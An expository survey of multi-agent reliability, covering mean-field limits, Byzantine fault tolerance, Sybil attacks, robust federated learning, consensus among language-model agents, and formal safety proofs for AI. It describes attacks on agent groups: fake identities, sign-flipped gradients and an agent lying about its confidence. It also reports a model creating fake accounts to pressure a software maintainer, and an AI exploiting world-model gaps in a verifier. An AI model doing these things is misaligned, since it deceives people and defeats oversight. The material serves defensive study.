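In a very large group, a single agent has little effect, and the others affect each agent only through their overall mix. Mean-field approximations use this to replace a finite group with an infinite one, whose mix changes predictably.

For example, suppose each of N robots is either busy or free, and its next state depends only on its own state, its policy and the share m of robots that are busy. If all the robots follow the same policy, the expected share at the next step is a function f(m). The actual share equals f(m) in an infinite group but varies by chance in a finite one. If the robots' random moves are independent once m is known, the standard deviation of the next share is at most 1/(2√N), by the same formula as for independent votes.

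These chance errors then feed into later steps. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the expected gap between the finite and infinite groups satisfies

next gap ≤ L × current gap + 1/(2√N).

If the finite and infinite groups start from the same share, the gap between their shares after T steps is at most (1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)/(2√N). This bound gives the well-known error of order 1/√N. If the rewards also change smoothly with m, a policy designed for the infinite group loses reward of the same order when used in the finite one.

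The constant in front of 1/√N can be large. With L = 0.9, the sum in brackets never exceeds 10, so for 10,000 robots the gap stays below 5 percentage points indefinitely. With L = 1.1, the bound for the same number of robots is 29 points after 20 steps, and it keeps growing. For a team of four, the chance error in a single step can be 25 points.

The approximation suits open groups because the policy does not depend on N. If 100 of 10,000 robots leave, the share of busy robots changes by at most about one point. It still requires the robots to be interchangeable, which rules out a team with a leader, and each robot must respond to the overall mix rather than to nearby robots. Their random moves must also be independent. If a shared cause such as a network fault gives the moves a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a share near one half stays at about 16 points even in an infinite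 group, for the same reason that adding correlated voters eventually stops making a vote more accurate.

### Policies run with a different number of agents

Mean-field theory is of little use for a team of four or five robots, so researchers test such teams by experiment. In *Post-Training Policy Replication*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) trained four agents to collect objects on a 49 by 25 grid, and a manager assigned each agent a region.

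An earlier network design gave each agent a separate input map for every member of the team, so a network trained with four agents could not accept a fifth. Takahagi and colleagues put all nearby agents on one map, then copied one trained agent's policy to every member of a new team without further training. Training each team size separately would take a lot of computation, because five possible regions per agent allow 625 combinations of instructions for four agents and 390,625 for eight. They estimate that a 99% chance of seeing every combination at least once requires about 6,900 rounds of training for four agents and 6.8 million for eight.

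| Team size | Result with copies of a policy trained in a team of four |
|---|---|
| 3 | About as many objects as a team trained at that size, and a higher total reward |
| 4 | Slightly worse |
| 5 | Slightly worse |
| 6 and 8 | Agents worked in their assigned regions; no comparison with a trained team |

These results are averages over the choice of which agent to copy. The team of four is a useful control because its size had not changed, so its loss must come from the copying, which removes the differences the four agents developed in training. Some of the loss in the team of five probably has the same cause. Teams that copied the best of the four policies outperformed teams trained at each size from three to five, though choosing a policy by its results tends to overstate its performance. Further training from a copied policy also beat training from scratch, with up to 90% fewer rounds.

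The total reward in this game combines objects collected with penalties for collisions. A team with a similar or higher reward may therefore be less safe, because extra objects can make up for extra collisions. Takahagi and colleagues also stress that even if a network can accept the input from a larger team, the team may not coordinate well.

Another approach is to vary the team size during training. In Akman and Kucharski's method, a central "teacher" network receives every agent's observations and summarises how the team needs to coordinate. Each agent learns to predict its part of this summary from its own observations, and after training it acts without the teacher. On three cooperative tasks, these agents earned higher rewards than agents trained with three standard methods, both at team sizes used in training and at new ones. However, the team stayed the same within each run, so the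 experiment did not test agents joining or leaving during a task.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a network which generates a different policy for each agent maintained its performance at every team size tested, inside and outside the training range. Competing methods stagnated or got worse, and one could not run with a different number of agents. Such evidence covers only the tasks and sizes tested, and it provides no equivalent of the factor 1 − 1/(n−1), from which a designer can work out what to expect from a group of any size.

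### Learned collision-avoidance certificates

Designers usually want a proof that vehicles will not collide, as well as good average performance. A control barrier function provides that proof. It assigns each state a number that is positive or zero when the state is safe, and is paired with a controller that keeps that number from becoming negative. If the vehicles start in a safe state and the controller can always find a suitable command, they stay safe.

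*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) uses a barrier that requires the time τ to a collision between each pair of aircraft to stay above a minimum. It defines τ under an assumed rule for how one aircraft pursues the other. The safety proof does not carry over to the deployed controller, which uses a neural network's estimate of τ, because that estimate can be too high. With a minimum of 2 seconds, for example, an estimate of 2.1 seconds would count as safe even if the true time were 1.6.

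Training the network so that its estimate never exceeds the true τ would restore the guarantee against the assumed pursuit rule, but would make the controller somewhat more cautious than necessary. The estimate would have to meet this condition in every state the aircraft can reach, not only in the training examples. The learned controller lacks this guarantee, but in long simulations without hostile aircraft, its collision rate was of the same order as that of a controller with an exact distance-based barrier.

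Even an exact barrier protects the aircraft only if some command satisfies all the constraints at once. Limited engine power, tight spaces and random disturbances can each make this impossible. Adding aircraft makes the constraints harder to satisfy, since each aircraft must avoid all the others. A turn that keeps an aircraft clear of three neighbours may take it towards a fourth, so a certificate that works for each pair does not guarantee that a larger group has a safe command.

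## Tolerating faulty agents when anyone can join

Most algorithms for groups with changing membership assume that each agent follows the rules while it is present. Some theorems instead allow a number of agents to have Byzantine faults, meaning they may behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different messages to different peers. Such an agent may be a broken sensor, a buggy program or a deliberate attacker. These theorems hold only if faulty agents are a small enough share of the group, so they depend on knowing how many agents there are.

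### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. A commander orders the other generals, the lieutenants, to attack or retreat. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
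- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

With a commander and two lieutenants, A and B, no method can cope with one traitor if messages are unsigned. The argument compares three cases:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. B is a traitor and tells A that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, A must attack.
2. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to retreat. A is a traitor and tells B that the order was to attack. By the second condition, B must retreat.
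3. The commander is a traitor who orders A to attack and B to retreat. Both lieutenants truthfully report their orders to each other. A has received the same messages as in case 1, so A attacks. B has received the same messages as in case 2, so B retreats. Two loyal lieutenants have done different things, which violates the first condition.

More rounds of messages do not help, because the traitors in cases 1 and 2 can keep sending what a loyal lieutenant would send in case 3, and the traitor in case 3 can keep answering each lieutenant as a loyal commander would.

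The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let nine generals cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing three of the nine. One traitor would control only three parts, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. In general, n participants can tolerate f arbitrary faults only if n is at least 3f + 1.

That number is also enough. With four generals, each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions, so they make the same choice. Larger groups repeat this relaying in several layers, which takes up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages for ten generals and three traitors.

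Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit. In case 1, B could no longer invent an order to retreat, and in case 3, the lieutenants could show each other the conflicting orders that the commander had signed. Lamport and colleagues proved that signed messages work for any number of traitors, provided a general can tell when a message is missing.

### How one extra identity breaks the bound

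On the internet, a missing message may only be late. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol for servers on such a network. It needs 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f faulty ones, even though it uses signatures. Because the f faulty servers may never answer, a group of n servers has to be able to proceed after n − f replies. But the silent servers may be honest and slow, so f of those replies could come from faulty servers. The remaining n − 2f honest replies outnumber the faulty ones only if n − 2f > f, which again means n > 3f.

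With ten servers and up to three faults, a decision requires seven votes. Any two sets of seven share at least four servers, so at least one honest server belongs to both, and it will not vote for two conflicting decisions.

If the attacker who controls the three faulty servers adds one more identity, there are eleven participants, four of them faulty, but tolerating four faults requires thirteen participants. No voting threshold can then both prevent conflicting decisions and ensure that the group can reach one. If seven votes are still enough, the four faulty identities can vote for one decision with three honest servers and for the opposite decision with three others. If the group raises the threshold to eight, the four can block every decision by staying silent, because there are only seven honest servers.

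If an honest newcomer joined, the group would have eleven participants and three faults. That is still within the bound, but the servers would have to raise the threshold to eight. The protocol therefore needs an up-to-date count of participants even when no newcomer is hostile.

An attacker who starts with nothing needs half as many identities as there are honest participants. Against seven honest servers, four identities are enough.

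### One party posing as many

Lamport and colleagues assumed that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, and suggested connecting processors by fixed lines. Strangers on the internet have no such lines, and although they can sign their messages, a receiver can only use the signatures to tell that two messages came from the same identity, not that two identities belong to different parties.

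Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), gave the forging of multiple identities its name. He argued that without a trusted authority, the only direct way for two identities to prove that they are distinct is to perform a task that one party could not perform alone. For example, each might have to solve a different computational puzzle within a short time. This test has several weaknesses:

- A party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as 100 members.
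- Everyone has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise one computer can pass it again and again under new names.
- If members can admit newcomers by vouching for them, and q vouchers are enough, then q attackers can admit as many false identities as they like.

Douceur concluded that large systems cannot realistically meet the conditions that would prevent these attacks, such as nearly equal resources for every member. He also warned that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that assign those addresses.

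Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) proved a stronger result in *Permissionless Consensus*. If anyone can create identities freely and nothing limits the attackers' resources, no protocol can guarantee agreement, however small the share of attackers. Their proof resembles the argument about the three generals. Suppose 100 parties must agree on 0 or 1. If all of them are given the same value, they must choose it.

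1. Ninety-nine honest parties start with 0. The one attacker invents 99 more who claim to have started with 1. The honest parties must choose 0.
2. One honest party, P, starts with 0, and 98 honest parties start with 1. The attacker invents 98 parties with 0 and one with 1. P again sees 99 identities with each value, just as in the first case, so P chooses 0. The other honest parties must agree with P.
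3. All 100 parties are given 1, but P is now a second attacker, and both attackers behave exactly as they did in the second case. The 98 honest parties must choose 1. But they see the same messages as in the second case, in which they chose 0.

Only two of the 100 parties are faulty, and the argument also works for two in a million. It holds even if messages always arrive on time and the set of parties is fixed and known, because each party can still use any number of identities. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point to an earlier protocol that works for an unknown number of participants if each has exactly one identity. A protocol may therefore not need a membership list, but it does need a way to stop one party from counting as several.

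### What can replace a fixed membership

Systems that anyone can join usually base a party's influence on something harder to copy than an identity. Proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, bases it on computing power by making participants solve puzzles by trial and error. Proof of stake bases it on how much of the network's currency a party has locked up. An attacker with 10% of the computing power or locked-up currency has the same influence under one name as under a thousand.

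| Mechanism | What the protocol counts | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Verified people or organisations | The checker is reliable, and attackers control too few verified identities |
| Proof of work | Computing power | Attackers have less than half of it, and messages arrive within a known time |
| Proof of stake | Locked-up currency | Attackers have less than a third of it, and all honest holders are online |

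Proof of stake has the same one-third limit on faults as the classical bound, but measured in stake rather than number of agents. This limit applies to networks where messages may be late for an unknown period. If messages always arrive on time, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden give a limit of one half.

Both resource-based mechanisms give weaker guarantees than are possible with a fixed membership. When a protocol has no information about who is taking part, as in Bitcoin, it can make agreement highly probable but not certain. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that every deterministic protocol in this setting can run forever without reaching a decision, even if attackers have a tiny share of the resources. If honest participants can also go offline without notice and messages can be late for an unknown period, even probable agreement is impossible, with or without attackers, because participants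 can't tell whether someone has left or their messages are late.

Identity checks are harder to apply to AI agents than to people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that a fingerprint or iris scan can show that a person is unique, but an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, and no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes linking every agent to a legally verified owner. A protocol could then count owners instead of agents, but this would bring back a trusted authority and would not stop owners from colluding.

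Reputation is a weaker substitute. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base in which new agents have very little voting weight and gain more only after others approve their contributions. If a newcomer's weight were 1% of an established member's, 100 new identities would still have as much combined weight as one established member. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges this weakness and recommends additional defences such as rate limits. Established identities can also be fake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses three false identities to write good reviews of a fourth.

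The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of 88 each (Fortune, 2026). A Wiz researcher told Fortune that he could register a million agents in minutes. A majority vote on such a site could reflect the wishes of a few people, although owning many agents is not in itself an attack. Agents may also create false identities on their own initiative. In a July 2026 test that the UK AI Security Institute describes in its *Incident Report*, a model created fake accounts to press a software maintainer to approve its code.

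### Robust averaging in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. A single malicious client can move the average arbitrarily far by sending a large enough gradient.

The trimmed mean is one robust alternative. For each weight in the model, the server sorts the clients' values, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious one sends 1,000. The ordinary average is about 201. With f = 1, the server discards 0.9 and 1,000, and the remaining values average 1.1, close to the honest clients' average of 1.05.

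The rule works if at most f clients are malicious and f is less than half the total. If a malicious value survives the trimming, the server has discarded f values at least as large. At most f − 1 of those can be malicious, so at least one is honest. The same holds for the f smallest values, so every surviving value lies between two honest ones. The limit is one half instead of one third because a trusted server collects all the values and sends everyone the same result, so a malicious client cannot send different values to different clients.

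A value between two honest ones is useful only if the honest values are close together. Suppose that four honest clients send 0, 0, 0 and 10, because only one hospital has patients with a certain disease. The honest average is 2.5. If a malicious client sends 0, the server discards one 0 and the 10, and the result is 0. The malicious value matches most of the honest ones, yet it causes the model to learn nothing from the hospital with the disease. The result would be the same if the fifth client were honest and had no such patients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that robust rules can fail this way even without attackers.

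Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much such differences lower the tolerable share of malicious clients. They assume that for every setting of the model's weights, the honest gradients gᵢ and their average g satisfy

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

G limits how much clients disagree even when the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast the disagreement grows with that gradient. Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

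f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With B = 0 this is the usual one half, but with B² = 2 it is only a quarter. Below the limit, some error is still unavoidable, and in the worst case it is at least proportional to

G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

For 20 clients and B² = 2, the fraction is 0.17 with two malicious clients and 1 with four. With five malicious clients, the denominator is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

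They also trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, giving each of ten honest clients images of only one digit. The malicious clients reversed the sign of their gradients. All four robust rules they tested, including the trimmed mean, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. With ten honest clients, that takes four attackers, whereas the older theory would have allowed up to nine.

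Bucketing is meant to reduce the differences first. The server puts the clients into random groups, averages within each group, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. But one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that with groups of two, this can lower the share of malicious clients the rule tolerates from one half to a quarter. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that random grouping also gives no worst-case guarantee, because in some rounds it may not reduce the differences at all. That paper's alternative is to average each gradient with those most similar to it, but the digit experiment in which all four rules failed already included this step.

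All these limits are fractions of the number of clients, so an attacker can exceed them by adding false clients (a Sybil attack). With 100 honest clients, an attacker needs 100 false ones to reach one half but only 34 to pass a quarter. The server also has to choose f in advance, and it can't easily measure B because it doesn't know which clients are honest.

### Language-model agents with faulty members

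Groups of language-model agents face the same problem when they must agree on one answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) predicts that hostile agents will become common as developers run more agents on open networks.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether such groups can agree. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the honest agents all agreed on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds. They had no preference for any particular number.

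In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded even with no faulty agents. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones made success even rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They seldom settled on an invalid result.

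Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models and one attack strategy, with 25 runs per setting, so stronger models may do better. But the task is trivial for ordinary software. If no agent is faulty, they can all adopt the smallest number proposed in the first round. The theorem of Lamport and colleagues covers participants that follow a particular algorithm exactly, which a language model negotiating in its own words does not do. A designer can avoid this problem by letting the models propose answers and using conventional code to reach agreement.

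Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that groups of seven agents could tolerate six faulty ones. In their method, agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence. Most of the "faulty" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, which may explain why the result seems to break the one-third bound. In one set of tests on school mathematics problems, 59% to 70% of the agents' answers were right before any exchange. If the six faulty agents had always been wrong, at most 14.3% could have been right.

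In another version, the starting accuracy was 14.3%, and all seven agents reached the right answer when every agent could communicate with every other. That version reads each agent's confidence from its internal activations, using a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. A hostile agent on an open network has no reason to reveal its real activations. Each test also used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues had chosen because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly.

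In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the method on groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that lied about its confidence by always reporting 100%. They compared it with their own method, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to F of those that score worse than its own, and then revises its answer.

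| Task | Who judges confidence | Accuracy before exchange | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | Sender | 52.7% | 42.3% |
| Mathematics (100 problems) | Receiver | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | Sender | 69.0% | 14.3% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | Receiver | 69.5% | 69.5% |

These figures are for groups in which every agent could communicate with every other. A single lying agent ruined the earlier method's results on the common-sense questions. The new method prevented this damage but added little accuracy. In mathematics, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 26% to 34%, while the strong agents' fell from 81% to 78%.

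Lee and colleagues set F to 3 in a group of seven, which also exceeds the one-third bound. This is possible because their theorem guarantees something weaker than agreement, namely that a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it scores below all the reliable agents' answers. If the agent's own judgement is poor, a wrong answer can still score highest. The theorem also assumes a fixed network in which no agent outside the faulty set has more than F faulty neighbours, and a newcomer with several identities could violate that assumption.

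### One fault in every copy

A Byzantine fault-tolerance theorem holds for any f faulty participants, whether or not their faults are independent. Designers rely on independence when they argue that no more than f participants will be faulty. Castro and Liskov state this assumption explicitly, and recommend that each server run different code on a different operating system, with its own password and administrator.

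Running ten copies of one language model follows none of this advice. If a misleading document causes all ten to propose the same wrong answer, the protocol works as proved and they agree on that answer. If a malicious prompt makes all ten break the protocol, the guarantee no longer applies, because the theorem allows at most three faults.

Suppose a system of ten agents can tolerate up to three failures, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing during a task. If the agents fail independently, four or more fail together about once in 500,000 tasks. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, this happens about once in 1,000 tasks.

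Using several model families helps only if no family supplies more than f agents. With ten agents and f = 3, that takes at least four families. Three families are too few for the same reason that three generals are too few to tolerate one traitor, since each family makes up about a third of the group and any one could be faulty. Even with four families, a fault shared by any two would affect at least four agents, more than the three allowed, and measured error correlations show that different families do share mistakes.

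## Proofs of safety for whole AI systems

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system will not cause serious harm in the world. Such a proof would be much broader than a fault-tolerance theorem, which covers the messages that agents exchange, or a robustness certificate, which covers one network's answer to one input.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a proof of safety that a computer can check. They call such software proof-carrying code, and they want secure chips that refuse to run anything else. Under this scheme, if terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before acting.

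*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider research programme in which every guarantee has three components. The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Question it answers | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What could happen after each output? | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
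| Safety specification | Which outcomes are acceptable? | Ordinary language that another AI interprets | Formal rules that cover all the relevant harms |
| Verifier | Does the system meet the specification in the model? | Ad hoc tests | A proof, or a proven limit on the probability of failure |

Suppose a household robot moves at 2 metres per second, and the specification is that it must not hit the furniture. According to the world model, its brakes reduce its speed by at least 3 metres per second every second, so it can stop within 0.67 metres. If the robot always brakes 1 metre from an obstacle, the verifier can prove that it meets the specification. On a wet floor where the brakes reduce its speed by only 1.5 metres per second every second, the robot needs 1.33 metres to stop, so it hits the furniture at 1 metre per second. The proof is valid, but it relies on a minimum braking rate that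 the robot doesn't reach on the wet floor.

### The argument for requiring proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controlling AI that surpasses human abilities. Together with points that Omohundro added in a later online discussion, their argument has five premises:

1. If a system really has a safety property, a proof of that property exists.
2. If there is a way to violate the property, a powerful hostile AI may find it and use it.
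3. Tests cannot rule out a violation, and an adversary can manipulate other evidence.
4. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a simple program can check it.
5. Engineers can design systems whose safety is practical to prove.

The first premise relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. The premise is correct for a computer program considered on its own, since a computer has finitely many states and checking them all would amount to a proof. But that proof may be impossibly long, because just 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states.

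A safety proof for a physical machine takes someone's description of the machine and its surroundings as its axioms. A robot can be proved safe and still crash on a wet floor if the description leaves out wet floors. An incomplete description can also make it impossible to prove that a safe robot is safe, as may happen when it omits a fence that keeps people away.

The fourth premise is the strongest. Finding a proof may require an enormous search, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

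Critics of the fifth premise often cite Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop. Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, only the ones they choose to build. For example, it may be impossible to predict how long a program will take to solve a hard puzzle. But if the designer adds a time limit and a safe action for when time runs out, it is easy to prove that the program stops.

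This answers the objection for systems that engineers design with verification in mind, but nobody designs the individual weights of a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that most deployed systems will not be neural networks. Networks would learn useful algorithms during training, and other AI tools would extract these as ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues note that extracting them could be difficult, because a skill can be far more complex than the situation it applies to, just as a strategy for playing chess well is much more complex than the rules.

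Another option is to leave the network as it is and verify each plan it proposes before anyone carries it out. This avoids having to understand the network, but the world model has to predict the plan's effects.

### Objections about the physical world

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson accepted that AI would probably get better at writing proofs, but argued that, at least in the near future, no one could describe the relevant parts of the world accurately enough for those proofs to provide strong guarantees against the main threats from AI.

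Dickson argues that a proof covers only a model of the world. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the Perseverance Mars lander's own software would not make it fail. But he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

He also argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. For example, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

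Even a perfect model would need data about the current state of the world. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain would take more than a billion. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the laws of physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and to allow cautiously for what remains unknown.

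A proof about a design does not show that a particular machine matches that design. A buyer would have to check for manufacturing defects and hidden changes, and Dickson expects this to require continual physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, which would reduce the need for inspection after manufacture. Someone would still have to confirm that the factory built the hardware correctly.

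*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's earlier warning that a proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro considers this unlikely to matter soon, because known physics already predicts the results of experiments under everyday conditions very accurately. A more immediate difficulty is that engineers cannot calculate most everyday behaviour from fundamental physics, so they rely on approximations that each work only under certain conditions.

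### Proving something narrower

Omohundro's main reply was that a useful proof does not have to model the harm itself. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had judged it safe. The proof would cover the signature check and the hardware that enforces it, and nobody would have to simulate a human body. People at the authority would still decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would not cover their judgement. But the proven check would prevent anyone from bypassing the authority. Omohundro pointed out that many synthesisers on sale had no such controls.

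Another participant in the discussion pointed out a limit to this strategy. A program can carry a proof that certain attacks on it will fail, because this concerns the program's own behaviour. It is much harder to prove that the program will never damage another system. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere, so the proof would need a description of every system the program could reach.

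Omohundro also pointed to bridges, which engineers build successfully using established equations and safety rules. A computer could prove that a new design follows those rules. A critic replied that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries and called for better models. This creates a tension in the original argument, because the more capable the hostile AI in the second premise is, the more accurate the world model has to be.

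A proof does not always need a detailed simulation. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on an ideal spring. Its total energy stays constant, which limits how far the weight can move, even if nobody calculates its position at each moment. Lyapunov functions provide similar limits for controllers. Nobody knows whether equally simple quantities exist for an advanced AI system that interacts with people.

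### World models that include uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can allow a range of behaviour instead of making exact predictions, as long as the verifier proves safety for everything in that range. For the household robot, the model could allow for weak brakes and for people who walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. In the worst case, the robot takes 1.33 seconds to stop and travels 1.33 metres, while a person walks 2.67 metres towards it. To be sure of stopping before they touch, it has to brake whenever someone comes within 4 metres. This guarantee holds on wet floors, but the robot could hardly move in an occupied home.

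A guarantee can also include the probability that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in which this probability is at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps in the model, they conclude that it will do so in reality with probability at least

(1−ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 1% and 50 steps, this is 60.5%. However, the formula needs a further assumption, such as independence between errors at different steps. If each step had a 1% chance of error but no run contained two errors, half of all runs would contain one, and the guarantee would be only 50%.

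The estimate of ε also has to hold for the plans that the AI chooses. Suppose the world model is wrong about one plan in a million. It would almost certainly be right about a plan chosen at random. But an AI that searches all million plans for the most effective one that the verifier will approve may well choose the one the model is wrong about, because a plan can look unusually good when the model leaves out the harm it would cause.

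Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more replies. First, they argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. But an AI breaking into a power station needs to predict only the obstacles on its route, while a proof of safety has to cover every kind of harm in the specification. Second, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

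Dickson replied that the probabilities would have to be extremely small to be useful. A guarantee that a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen no more than 1% of the time would not be reassuring, especially if attackers can keep trying. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend proofs as one of several layers of protection and do not expect them to replace other methods.

### Proofs written by AI

The labor of writing proofs used to be a major obstacle. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on seL4, the verified core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years.

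AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash.

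The project turned these tests into theorems. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical theorem guarantees that a test program will not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overwrite memory.

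The guarantees cover only single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V chips, and most of them rule out memory errors but not wrong answers. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy such a guarantee. Claude proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software: that it follows the published standard for its format.

These results weaken one of Dickson's arguments. He reasoned that proofs about drones or DNA synthesisers would be so valuable that some would already exist if they were remotely practical. Their absence is weaker evidence of impracticality now that proving, one of the main obstacles, takes so much less work. But Dickson also expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling and specification, and the software results are consistent with that, since the project started from tests and standards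 that people had already written.

A rule such as "this chatbot never gives harmful advice" has no comparable starting point. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would avoid this problem, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. A simpler measure used in place of harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once an AI optimises for it.

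Pure mathematics does not have this difficulty, because the truth of its theorems does not depend on any description of the physical world. Anthropic also describes how the researcher Tianyi Peng used Claude to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers, in about 13 million lines of code for the Lean proof checker.

### From code to the physical system

Even for software, a proof may cover only a model of the program that runs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software toolkit and received 16 sets of bug fixes after a few short prompts. The bugs were real, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a proof verifies only the AI's own model of the code. If that model leaves out a faulty feature, the proof can succeed while the fault remains in the code.

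*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reduces this risk by using software to translate cryptographic code into Lean before AI systems write the proofs. The proofs depend on the translation software being correct. Anthropic's proofs go further by covering the compiled instructions, so an error in the compiler cannot invalidate them.

Safety proofs for whole AI systems still assume that the chip works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. One such attack is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits change. A proof does not cover this attack if it assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people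 mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems described this way can still have bugs.

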